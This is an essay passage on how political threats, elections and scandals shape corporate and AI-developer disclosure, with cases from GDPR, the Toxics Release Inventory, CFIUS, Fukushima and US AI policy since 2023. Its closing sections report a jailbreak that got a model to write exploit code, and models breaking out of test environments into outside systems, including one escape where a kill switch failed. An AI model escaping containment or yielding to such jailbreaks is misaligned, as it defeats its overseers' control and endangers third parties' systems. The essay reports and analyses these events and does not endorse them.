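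The effect of threats to other industries is particularly relevant to AI, where one developer's scandal or one state's bill might change what all developers disclose. But a state that considers climate rules is likely to have residents who care about the climate, and some of them will be a company's employees and customers. They could push the company to disclose even without a threat of regulation. The fact that a company answered a questionnaire is also weak evidence that its answers are complete.

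Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their model of corporate self-restraint on releases of toxic chemicals in the American states around 1990. They could not observe the threat of regulation directly, so they used membership of conservation groups as a proxy, on the theory that organised citizens can lobby more easily. Factories cut their releases more in states where membership was higher. The threat of regulation may not explain this, since people who join conservation groups may also buy differently, vote differently and complain to the factory. The factories also reported their own releases, so part of the reduction could have been a change in reporting.

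A company that discloses under threat of a law may be trying to prevent the law or preparing for it. Neither study fully separates these motives. If a new government removes the threat, a company that was trying to prevent a law no longer has a reason to disclose, while one that was preparing has already paid for the staff and measurements, so it can continue cheaply and may do so for years. Researchers could learn a good deal about AI developers' motives by tracking what they stop publishing after a friendly government takes office.

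Venky Nagar, Jordan Schoenfeld and Laura Wellman (2019) studied uncertainty about government policy in general, which researchers commonly measure by how often newspapers write about it. When uncertainty was high, the gap between the prices at which investors would buy and sell a share widened, a sign that some of them feared others knew more. Managers responded by voluntarily disclosing more, but this offset only part of the widening. Bond and Zeng's model, by contrast, predicts that a cautious company will stay silent. Both results can hold if managers publish ordinary news to calm investors but keep quiet about extreme news.

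Newspapers also write about policy uncertainty during recessions and wars, and managers might be responding to those events. To rule out this explanation, researchers need a source of political uncertainty that does not depend on the economy.

### Elections as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event that divides people or companies into groups almost at random. Elections for governor come fairly close to this because state law fixes their dates years ahead and different states vote in different years. In November 2026, 36 states elected governors and 14 did not. A boom or a war would affect companies in both groups. Audra Boone, Abby Kim and Joshua White use these elections as the source of political uncertainty in their research on company disclosure.

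The usual calculation is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (E₂ − E₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

E₁ and E₂ are the average amounts that companies in election states disclose before and during the election period, and N₁ and N₂ are the same averages for companies elsewhere. If companies in election states go from 10 announcements to 13 and the others go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of the election is one announcement. The calculation assumes that, without the election, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers check this by seeing whether disclosure changed by similar amounts in both groups in earlier years.

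This design measures the effect of an approaching election. It is much less useful for measuring the effect of a new government because, unlike the date of an election, the result isn't fixed in advance. Voters may remove a governor because of a scandal or an accident, which could also change what companies disclose. Researchers therefore compare places where a party's candidate barely won with places where one barely lost. Something as arbitrary as the weather can decide a race that close, so the places should otherwise be similar. Even then, the new governor also brings policies on taxes, energy and schools, and a company may be reacting to any of them.

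Statistical studies of AI disclosure are difficult because there are too few companies in too few places. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all headquartered in California, which elected a governor in 2026. Microsoft and Amazon are in Washington state, which did not. Suppose all four Californian companies increased their disclosure by more than both Washington companies did. Even if the election had no effect, this pattern would occur by chance once in 15 times, or 6.7 percent of the time, because there are 15 ways to pick two companies out of six. Researchers usually want that figure below 5 percent, which no result from these six companies could achieve. Collecting more system cards from each company would not help much, because one company's system cards resemble each other.

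The groups would not be properly separate either. California's disclosure law can reach developers with headquarters elsewhere, so an election there can also affect a company in Seattle. A presidential election affects every American developer at once, so it leaves no comparison group in the country.

Developers also choose when to release a model, and they usually publish the system card with it. Public companies have to report every quarter, even near an election, but a developer with alarming results could delay the model until after the election. A drop in disclosure before an election might therefore mean only that companies had postponed their releases.

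Researchers could learn more by comparing how much each company discloses on different topics. For example, a presidential candidate might promise to require reports on cyberattacks but not on energy use, and developers might then publish more about cyberattacks but no more about energy. A general trend towards openness could not explain that difference, although developers might also have published more about cyberattacks because their new models were much better at hacking.

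### Hazardous information and other audiences

Financial researchers can measure disclosure by counting announcements because more information usually helps investors. Frontier AI developers, however, have good reasons to keep some details private, and these reasons grow stronger as models improve. A developer might drop the pathogens section from its system card after an election because nobody in government was asking for it anymore, or because the new model was capable enough that publishing the section would be dangerous. Counting pages would not distinguish these cases. Financial researchers can also test whether disclosure worked by checking whether the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, but no market price measures whether a regulator has understood a model's risks.

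The managers whom Nagar and colleagues studied also had a direct financial reason to disclose more, because uncertain investors pay less for shares and reassuring them makes it cheaper for the company to raise money. An AI developer gets no such benefit from disclosing that its model can help plan an attack, unless investors take this as proof that the model is powerful. I therefore do not expect political uncertainty to make AI developers more open about dangerous capabilities merely because it makes managers more open about earnings.

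Reid and Toffel's result should carry over better, since emissions, like test results, interest regulators and campaigners as well as investors. Investors still played a part, because the Carbon Disclosure Project sent its questionnaire on behalf of large institutional shareholders. Emissions totals are also harmless to publish, and outsiders can estimate them roughly from the fuel a company burns, whereas outsiders have no such check on a developer's test results. A credible threat of regulation will therefore probably get more AI developers to publish something, but not necessarily their most alarming findings.

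## Earlier cases in privacy, chemicals, nuclear power and investment screening

There are not yet enough similar cases of AI disclosure for statistical studies. Researchers can instead follow an older rule from the event that drew attention to the problem through several elections, and see who drafted it, who opposed it and how each new government treated it. Some older rules impose disclosure duties much like those legislators now propose for AI developers. One of them, on toxic chemicals, has stayed in force under seven US presidents.

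### The GDPR and the Snowden leaks

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in January 2012. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a final text. The proposal allowed fines of up to 2 percent of a company's worldwide income, and American technology firms lobbied hard to weaken it.

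By the spring of 2013, companies lobbying to weaken the EU's data protection bill were succeeding. Good Authority (2018) reports that members of Parliament copied companies' proposals word for word into their amendments, of which Moulonguet counts 3,998. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member in charge of the bill, complained at the end of May that Parliament was only watering down existing law. About a week later, newspapers published the first documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, on how the agency collected user data from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and others. In March 2014, Parliament voted 621 to 10 for a stronger text than the Commission had proposed.

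Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, reconstructs these events from documents and interviews, and uses newspaper coverage to measure salience. He found that coverage of internet privacy in leading papers in the five largest EU countries tripled after the leaks. By his account, American officials had lobbied alongside the companies in Brussels, but after the leaks the companies had to distance themselves from their own government.

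The tripling is less informative than it seems because Rossi's search counted any article containing both "internet" and "privacy". A report on American spies would count even if it never mentioned the GDPR. Newspapers certainly covered surveillance more, but that doesn't show how many readers cared about a bill on company data.

In *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, Kalyanpur and Newman (2019) argue that public attention hurts foreign companies in particular, because campaigners can point to their lobbying to discredit domestic companies on the same side. In an earlier version of the work, *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, Newman (2016) used leaked business position papers to compare what companies asked for with what they got on five components of the GDPR. Many companies had wanted to drop the duty to tell customers about data breaches,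 which is the part of the GDPR most like a duty to report AI incidents. The duty stayed in, and the final wording followed the advice of European Digital Rights, a network of privacy groups.

Laurer and Seidl (2020), in *Regulating the European data-driven economy*, studied how the debate itself changed. They used discourse network analysis, in which researchers record who makes which claims and link people who make the same ones. If a table A has a row for each person, a column for each claim and a 1 wherever a person makes a claim, the links are:

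W = AAᵀ

Each entry of W counts the claims that two people share. If a conservative legislator shares one claim with a privacy campaigner before the leaks and four afterwards, the link between them strengthens from 1 to 4. Laurer and Seidl conclude that the leaks fundamentally changed the coalitions and gave policymakers a reason to distance themselves from business. The method covers only statements that researchers can read, and politicians can change their public arguments without changing what they accept in private.

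That matters because the Council did much of its bargaining in private. Hildén (2019), in *The Politics of Datafication*, compared successive versions of the law with lobbyists' papers, partly using plagiarism-detection software. He agrees that the leaks changed Parliament's position, but found that they had little effect on the Council, which mostly sided with business. The final GDPR resembled the Council's text more than Parliament's. Rossi's evidence ends with the March 2014 vote, two years before the law passed, so it doesn't show how much of Parliament's victory survived.

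The leaks probably saved particular provisions, including breach notification, rather than the whole law. Hildén found that the Commission's draft was already closer to what civil society wanted than to what business wanted, although business had dominated the consultations. Laurer and Seidl attribute this to existing privacy institutions, which gave data protection advocates a strong position inside the Commission. Moulonguet gives more weight to Albrecht and his committee than to outside events. The same leaks might have achieved less if a member friendlier to industry had been in charge.

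Because the old European Parliament had formally adopted its position on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) two months before the election, the new members inherited it and did not have to start again. The GDPR took effect in May 2018. Six of the ten largest fines have been against Meta and its subsidiaries, according to EPIC's *The Seven Year Itch*.

Pressure to loosen the GDPR came later and without a scandal. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach to regulators, and requiring them to report only breaches likely to pose a high risk to people. A month later the Martens Centre (2025), the think tank of Europe's main centre-right party, argued that organisations without much power over data should be regulated lightly or not at all. The 2024 European elections had moved Parliament to the right, but worries about economic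 competitiveness had also grown, so the proposal cannot be attributed to the elections alone.

### Chemical releases after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in one night. A similar release in West Virginia followed about six months later, according to *More on EPCRA*, a history by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In October 1986, Congress passed a law on emergency planning for chemical accidents. One section required manufacturers to report every year how much of each listed chemical they released, and required the EPA to publish the figures for each factory in what became the Toxics Release Inventory.

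Bhopal was as clear a focusing event as any, but hardly anyone noticed the disclosure duty that followed. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, call it a last-minute addition to the bill. Two researchers working with the environmental group INFORM had explained to congressional staff why the public needed the data, and a Senate staffer helped turn the idea into legal text. Neither the EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest, because publishing figures seemed weak compared with limits backed by penalties. The duty covered routine releases, most of them lawful, rather than accidents like the one at Bhopal.

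More than 19,000 factories sent in over 74,000 reports for the first year, 1987, according to the EPA (2015). Reported releases then fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999. Disclosure explains only part of that fall. Most of the fall came in the first five years, when cheap improvements were available, and a 1990 law imposed new controls on toxic air pollution. Graham and Miller also found that three paper mills accounted for 40 percent of the fall in releases to surface water, and one of them had closed. Total toxic waste, most of which factories recycle or treat, rose by 5 percent from 1991 to 1999, though manufacturing output grew by 48 percent.

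As people learned to use the inventory, it gained defenders willing to fight for it, which disclosure duties seldom have. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched a website that showed anyone the local polluters by postcode. The head of the chemical manufacturers' association promptly warned members that they would have to cut pollution further. An encyclopedia article, *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (1986)*, records that in June 1996 the House of Representatives, under pressure from communities, removed substantial cuts to the inventory's funding from a budget bill. Republicans had taken control of the House the year before.

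The first successful attempt to loosen the inventory expanded the use of a shorter form. Factories with small amounts of a chemical could already file a short certificate, Form A, instead of the detailed Form R. In December 2006, under President George W. Bush, the EPA raised the limit for most chemicals from 500 to 5,000 pounds of waste a year, of which a factory could release up to 2,000 pounds. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, testified that some 3,500 factories could switch nearly 22,200 reports to the short form.

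This change could remove only a small share of the detailed data nationally, but all of it for some towns. The EPA (2009) estimated that 5.7 million pounds of releases a year might disappear from detailed reports, roughly a third of one percent of the 1.7 billion pounds that manufacturers had reported for 1999. Of the postcodes with detailed reports, 47 percent stood to lose at least one, and 557 postcodes stood to lose all of them.

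Congress cancelled the change in March 2009, in a clause of a large spending bill, and the EPA restored the old form the next month. The agency estimated that this would cost companies about $7.4 million a year, or $538 a report. GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) had suggested that Congress consider such a step, and GAO says its work was a large part of the reason Congress acted. But Democrats had controlled Congress since January 2007, and bills to reverse the rule were already before it that year. The reversal passed only after a new president took office in January 2009. Because there was no new disaster and little public attention, this is one of the better examples of a change of government affecting disclosure by itself.

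Congress returned the rule to its earlier form only "until any future action taken by the Administrator", so a later head of the EPA could try to change it again.

### When the statute outlives the rule

American agencies often write the detailed rules that carry out a statute. A new government can remove such a rule and still be legally required to replace it, as happened with a rule on payments by oil and mining companies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to reform banking after the financial crisis, also required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make oil, gas and mining companies disclose what they paid to governments. This requirement was meant to help people in resource-rich countries trace the money and had little to do with the crisis.

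A court struck down the SEC's first version of the rule in 2013, and the commission issued a second in June 2016. In February 2017 a Republican Congress passed a resolution cancelling it under the Congressional Review Act, and President Trump signed it. The act lets simple majorities in both houses reject a recent rule, which is much faster than the usual process for repealing one. The act also bars the agency from issuing substantially the same rule again unless Congress authorises it. Rules that an agency completes late in a presidency are therefore easier to undo than older ones.

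But Congress had left the section of the Dodd-Frank Act in place. In December 2020, still under President Trump, the SEC issued a third version. It exempted many smaller companies and let others combine similar projects within the same province or state, which made it harder to tell what they had paid for each contract. The first reports under it arrived in 2024, fourteen years after Congress had asked for them. By then, BP and Shell had been publishing their payments for years under European Union rules.

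No statute specifically required the SEC's climate rule, which the commission based on its general power to protect investors. The rule, adopted in March 2024, required public companies to report serious climate risks, and larger ones to report their emissions if these were important to investors. States and companies sued, and the commission suspended the rule that April while the case continued. In March 2025, after President Trump's return, it voted to stop defending the rule, and the new commissioners had no statutory duty to write a replacement. The election was not the only cause, since the rule was already suspended under President Biden and might have lost in court anyway.

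Congress can protect one duty better than another within the same statute. In December 2019 it passed a defence law with two provisions on PFAS, long-lasting chemicals used in products such as non-stick pans. One added PFAS directly to the Toxics Release Inventory, and EPA's *History of the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program (List)* records the June 2020 rule implementing this for 172 of them. The statute also provides for later additions, and the EPA (2026) announced another in February 2026, while the government was cutting other environmental rules.

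The other provision required the EPA to collect data from every company that had made PFAS since 2011, but let the agency design the rule. President Biden's EPA issued a broad rule in 2023. Borst (2025), in *EPA carves out 'forever chemicals' reporting exemptions*, reported that the Trump administration would keep collecting the data but wanted more exemptions. One proposed exemption would cover companies that import finished products containing PFAS. The agency has postponed the reporting period three times, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes to Scale Back TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule*.

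A statute therefore mainly protects the requirements it spells out. If a federal AI law only required developers to report dangerous capabilities, and left the tests and deadlines to an agency, a hostile government could comply by issuing a narrow rule several years late. When this happened with oil payments, the public lost some years of data. Companies replace AI models within months, so a report that arrived three years late would have little practical use.

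### Security and the missing opposition

Business can also lose when politicians treat a rule as a matter of national security. CFIUS, a committee of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments in the United States. Until 2018, companies notified it voluntarily. That year, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act let the committee require advance notice of some deals and extended its reviews to smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

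Bauerle Danzman (2025), in *Securitized political economy, investment regulation and business influence in a geoeconomic era*, asks why companies that trade globally did so little to stop investment screening. She argues that when politicians present a rule as protection against a foreign threat, a company that complains about the cost looks unpatriotic, and describing its foreign ties may make the rule seem needed. When companies also can't predict which of them will bear the cost, they struggle to organise. She therefore expects them to lobby less, work through trade associations and save their objections for technical comments on the agency's draft rules.

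Congress treated opponents much as she describes. Only four of the 27 witnesses at seven hearings came from technology or finance. Senator John Cornyn accused opponents of wanting to protect their profits at the expense of national security. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, eventually endorsed the bill. An IBM executive still spoke out, telling Congress that the bill could be the most harmful unilateral trade restriction in decades.

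Her lobbying figures are less clear. The table adds an average for each organisation, calculated from her totals.

| Issue | Reported lobbying, $ million | Organisations | Average per organisation, $ million | Share from associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment screening | 582 | 242 | 2.4 | 61% |
| Tariffs | 1,196 | 1,265 | 0.9 | 57% |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership | 3,335 | 1,829 | 1.8 | 48% |
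| Data security | 4,644 | 2,216 | 2.1 | 46% |

Total lobbying spending on investment screening was low because few organisations took part, though those that did spent the most on average. This pattern is consistent with nervous companies staying away, but also with the law affecting fewer companies. American lobbying reports usually give one sum for everything an organisation lobbied on in a quarter, so the dollar figures may include much unrelated work. The associations' share was also only four percentage points higher than for tariffs.

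Industry did win one concession, the removal of a power to review American investments abroad. An executive order revived that power in 2023, and Congress enacted a version of it in December 2025. Investment controls kept expanding under presidents of both parties. When the Treasury drafted detailed rules for foreign investment, 39 of 56 comments asked it to exempt investors from additional friendly countries. The Treasury declined to broaden the exemption as they asked, but it did exclude anonymised medical records from its definition of sensitive data.

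Bauerle Danzman presents the case as a first check of whether her theory is plausible, not a definitive test. The case suggests that developers would find it harder to oppose a duty to report whether their models help with biological weapons than a duty to report energy use. But developers can also appeal to security by arguing that rules would let China overtake the United States. Opponents of investment screening made a similar argument and failed, though the president did not support them. A disclosure law won on security grounds may also keep the information from the public, since companies' filings to CFIUS are confidential.

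### One nuclear accident, several policies

The comparisons so far mostly follow one rule over time, while many other things also change. The March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant allows a comparison across countries, because governments everywhere learned of it within hours.

Germany closed its oldest reactors within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and that summer its parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. Italians voted overwhelmingly against a return to nuclear power in a referendum planned before the accident. The United Kingdom, however, kept its plans for new reactors. American regulators ordered extra safety equipment but approved two new reactors in Georgia in February 2012. Fear of nuclear accidents alone therefore cannot explain Germany's decision.

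Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement, an established Green party and experts who had worked on a nuclear phase-out for years. A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a phase-out in 2002, and Chancellor Angela Merkel's conservative coalition postponed it in 2010. The same coalition reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident, so a change of government cannot explain the reversal. The prospect of losing power may have contributed, since Merkel's party faced an important state election two weeks after the accident. The party lost that state, which it had governed for 58 years, and a Green politician became premier.

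The Democratic Party of Japan announced in September 2012 that it aimed to end nuclear power in the 2030s, but it lost office that December. The Liberal Democrats, who replaced it, dropped the aim and supported restarting reactors. But they kept the independent safety regulator that the previous government had created, and no reactor could restart without its approval. The first reactor restarted under the regulator's new safety standards in August 2015.

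Fukushima was also a failure of disclosure. In 2008 the plant's operator, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, far above what the plant could withstand. It told the regulator about the estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. TEPCO had doubted the assumptions behind the figure and asked for more research. An AI developer with an alarming but uncertain test result could easily do the same and delay telling a regulator.

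### Why the stricter side changed

David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) compares how the United States and Europe regulated health, safety and environmental risks from 1960 onward. The United States was usually stricter until about 1990. After that, Europe was more often the stricter one, for instance on chemicals, genetically modified food and hormones in beef.

Vogel gives three reasons. First, public alarm in Europe grew after a series of failures, above all "mad cow" disease, which the British government had told people would not harm them. Second, influential European officials became more willing to regulate, while Republicans in the United States turned against new regulation and the parties moved apart. Third, European governments accepted that they might act before the science was settled, while American agencies increasingly had to show that a risk was large enough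 to justify the cost.

The last reason matters for disclosure, because companies have more to fear from their own reports when a government waits for strong evidence before regulating. Vogel's account also gives reason for caution about predictions based on who won the latest election. The American shift lasted through the presidencies of Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, both Democrats, and most of the older American rules stayed in force. A new government may have more influence over whether new rules are adopted than over whether existing ones survive.

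### Cases that researchers never chose

In several of these cases, the rule was only loosely related to the event that made it possible. The inventory that followed the Bhopal accident covers routine pollution. A banking crisis led to disclosure by oil companies, and a scandal about government spying strengthened a law on companies' use of data. In each case, somebody already had a proposal and found a bill or an opportunity to pass it. A duty to report dangerous AI capabilities could likewise become law as a clause in a bill that voters demanded out of concern about children or electricity prices, and few of them would know about the clause.

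Later governments more often narrowed these duties than abolished them. They raised the threshold for using a short form, let companies combine projects, or proposed to exempt importers and extend a deadline. Changes like these rarely make the news. For AI, the definition of a reportable incident may matter more than whether a reporting law exists.

But these cases are well known because policy changed in them, which makes shocks look more powerful than they are. Suppose new rules follow ten of 100 scandals and eight of 100 similar issues without a scandal. The scandals would have raised the chance of a new rule by only two percentage points, but someone who studied only the ten rules that followed a scandal could argue convincingly that a scandal caused each one.

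Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of a book by Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, describes two scandals that changed little. In 2015 journalists revealed that ExxonMobil's scientists had modelled global warming accurately since the late 1970s while the company spent decades casting doubt on climate science. The revelation had no visible effect on American climate policy. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. In a survey soon afterwards, 31 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation.

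The ExxonMobil case does not fit well with the idea that developers should disclose because the public punishes concealment. Exxon concealed what it knew about climate change, journalists found out, and Congress did not act. Culpepper and Lee argue that Congress did not act because Americans had already made up their minds about climate change by 2015, whereas few had firm views on financial regulation in 2010. This explanation is plausible, and they have survey evidence that Americans are unusually certain they understand the climate issue. It would be more convincing if someone had classified the issues by how settled public opinion was before the scandals broke. The reviewer also points out that the book's best examples are at least ten years old, and that people now find it harder to agree on what a scandal means.

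Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing cases before they know the outcomes. James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues did so in 2005 for the comparison that interested Vogel. They drew 100 risks at random from a list of nearly 3,000 and scored how strictly the United States and Europe had regulated each one since 1970. They found that Europe had become slightly stricter relative to the United States, a much smaller shift than the famous disputes over beef and genetically modified crops would suggest. Researchers could do the same for AI by drawing incidents at random from a public database and recording whether any legislature acted within two years. Most of the incidents would probably have led to no legislation, but researchers need those cases to estimate how much an incident raises the chance of a law.

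## How US presidents have changed AI disclosure policy since 2023

Since July 2023, two US presidents have repeatedly changed what a frontier developer has to tell the federal government, but only one of these changes coincided with a new president taking office. President Trump removed a reporting duty on the day he returned to office in January 2025. In 2026 his administration began asking developers for early access to their models, and in June it used export controls to make one developer withdraw two models. The president, his party and his stated opposition to regulation had not changed, so something else must explain the shift in policy.

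| Period | What a developer had to tell federal officials | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to January 2024 | Nothing by law, but seven companies promised to share information about risks | Voluntary commitments |
| January 2024 to 20 January 2025 | Plans for very large training runs, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests | Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act |
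| 20 January 2025 to June 2026 | Nothing by law, but some developers let a federal institute test models before release | Agreements with the institute |
| From June 2026 | Nothing by law, but officials ask for early access to models that are very good at hacking | Executive Order 14409, with export controls as a threat |
| From summer 2026 | Documents and testimony that the Federal Trade Commission demands from particular companies | Consumer protection law |

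### From promises to a reporting duty

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to publish a report on each major new model, including as much about its tests for dangerous capabilities as they thought responsible to publish. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. Because the commitments needed no law, President Biden could announce them quickly, but officials had no direct way to enforce them.

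Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made part of this mandatory. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies training or planning to train very large models. A developer had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it) and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of its safety tests, including whether the model made biological weapons easier to acquire, could find and exploit software flaws, or could replicate itself.

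The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies about industries important to national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the risk of prison would presumably matter to its executives. Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to secure production in emergencies, not to supervise software, but Trump revoked the order before any court settled the question.

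The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Suppose a developer has 25,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading AI chip of the time managed in practice. It would reach the main threshold after:

10²⁶ / (25,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁷ seconds

That is about 116 days. No model on the market in October 2023 was publicly known to have crossed this threshold, so the order was aimed mainly at future models.

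A developer can easily work out in advance whether a training run will cross such a threshold, but a fixed number becomes outdated as training methods improve. At the slowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and a developer would not have to report the training run.

The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Act to compel reports. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a regular rule requiring quarterly reports, but it did not finish the rule before Biden left office, so the duty to report still depended on the order. Even a finished rule might not have done much to preserve reporting, since a new Commerce secretary could have stopped asking for the reports while the department worked on a repeal.

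The Act also restricts what officials may publish, so the reports were confidential. Outsiders could read the questions in the order but could not see how developers answered them.

### What the repeal removed

Trump campaigned on a promise to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He repealed the order within hours of taking office. Three days later he signed a new order telling officials to review agency actions under Biden's order and undo any that conflicted with his own policy. A change of president explains the repeal better than it explains any other step in the record. Trump promised the repeal before the election, so no incident, model or poll from January 2025 can account for it.

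The repeal ended the compulsory reports but left the testing arrangements in place. The Biden administration had set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before release. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a break with regulation. CAISI continued to test models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but developers now took part voluntarily, and those without agreements had no obligation to give the government reports or access to their models.

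GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes the July 2025 plan as an effort to win a race that the administration considered essential to security and the economy. The plan assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks with their developers, but it created no reporting duty. In December 2025, Trump signed an order asking the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, mainly to displace state laws.

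### A voluntary order and a compulsory withdrawal

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release widely. Officials began work on a response soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, describes ten weeks of work with the government on the approach behind the order Trump signed that month, so the work began around 21 April.

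Some officials publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The May draft was much weaker, since it ruled out compulsory licensing. It would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May, where executives from several companies were due to appear. He said he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Newsday. On 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit, without a ceremony.

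The order, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives in full, works as follows.

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may ask whether a model under development is covered.
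4. They may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
5. They may work with the government to choose those partners.

The 2026 order is narrower than Biden's in that it concerns only cyberattacks. In 2024, a developer with a large enough model had to report a test showing that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the 2026 order, the developer could keep that result to itself. But officials with access to a model can also learn things they would not learn from a report, because they can run their own tests without relying on the developer to choose the right ones or describe the results honestly.

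On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

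The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) adds that Amazon's report made the White House worry about Chinese access. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it, since the other models were on the market.

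On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, notify them of significant jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) and send them its misuse reports before publication. Anthropic made these promises voluntarily, but after the government had taken its best product off the market for 18 days.

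Other developers may have concluded that openness about capabilities is risky. Anthropic had advertised how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a weapon in its publicity. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things as Fable 5 in the disputed test, but the government took no action against it. But the controls also followed a report from outside the company, so a developer could equally conclude that it should find and report the flaws in its safeguards before somebody else does.

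### September's warnings and the Accord

During the summer, companies disclosed that models had broken out of their test environments and into other people's systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four such cases at Anthropic and mentions others at Meta and OpenAI. In September, OpenAI also paused training after a model escaped containment and a kill switch failed, according to *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026).

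Company leaders were by then asking for a slower pace. The Associated Press reported in September that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had sought a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could discuss safety with each other. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies must disclose serious risks in a prospectus, so this warning was less voluntary than Amodei's speeches. Developers' public warnings also did not reflect everything they knew. Basu cites a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

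On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In one page of text, they agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including risks of cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
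- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

None of these layers involves a report to the government. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and TechSpot notes that companies can apparently choose their evaluators and keep the findings private. The 2023 commitments provided for more disclosure because they included public reports on new models, but the Accord goes further in requiring outside auditors and a board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and it sets no penalty for breaking it.

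The White House later set deadlines for carrying out the Accord. According to Reuters, the six companies agreed to set up their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If both deadlines are met, the auditors will start work a month before they have common standards to check against.

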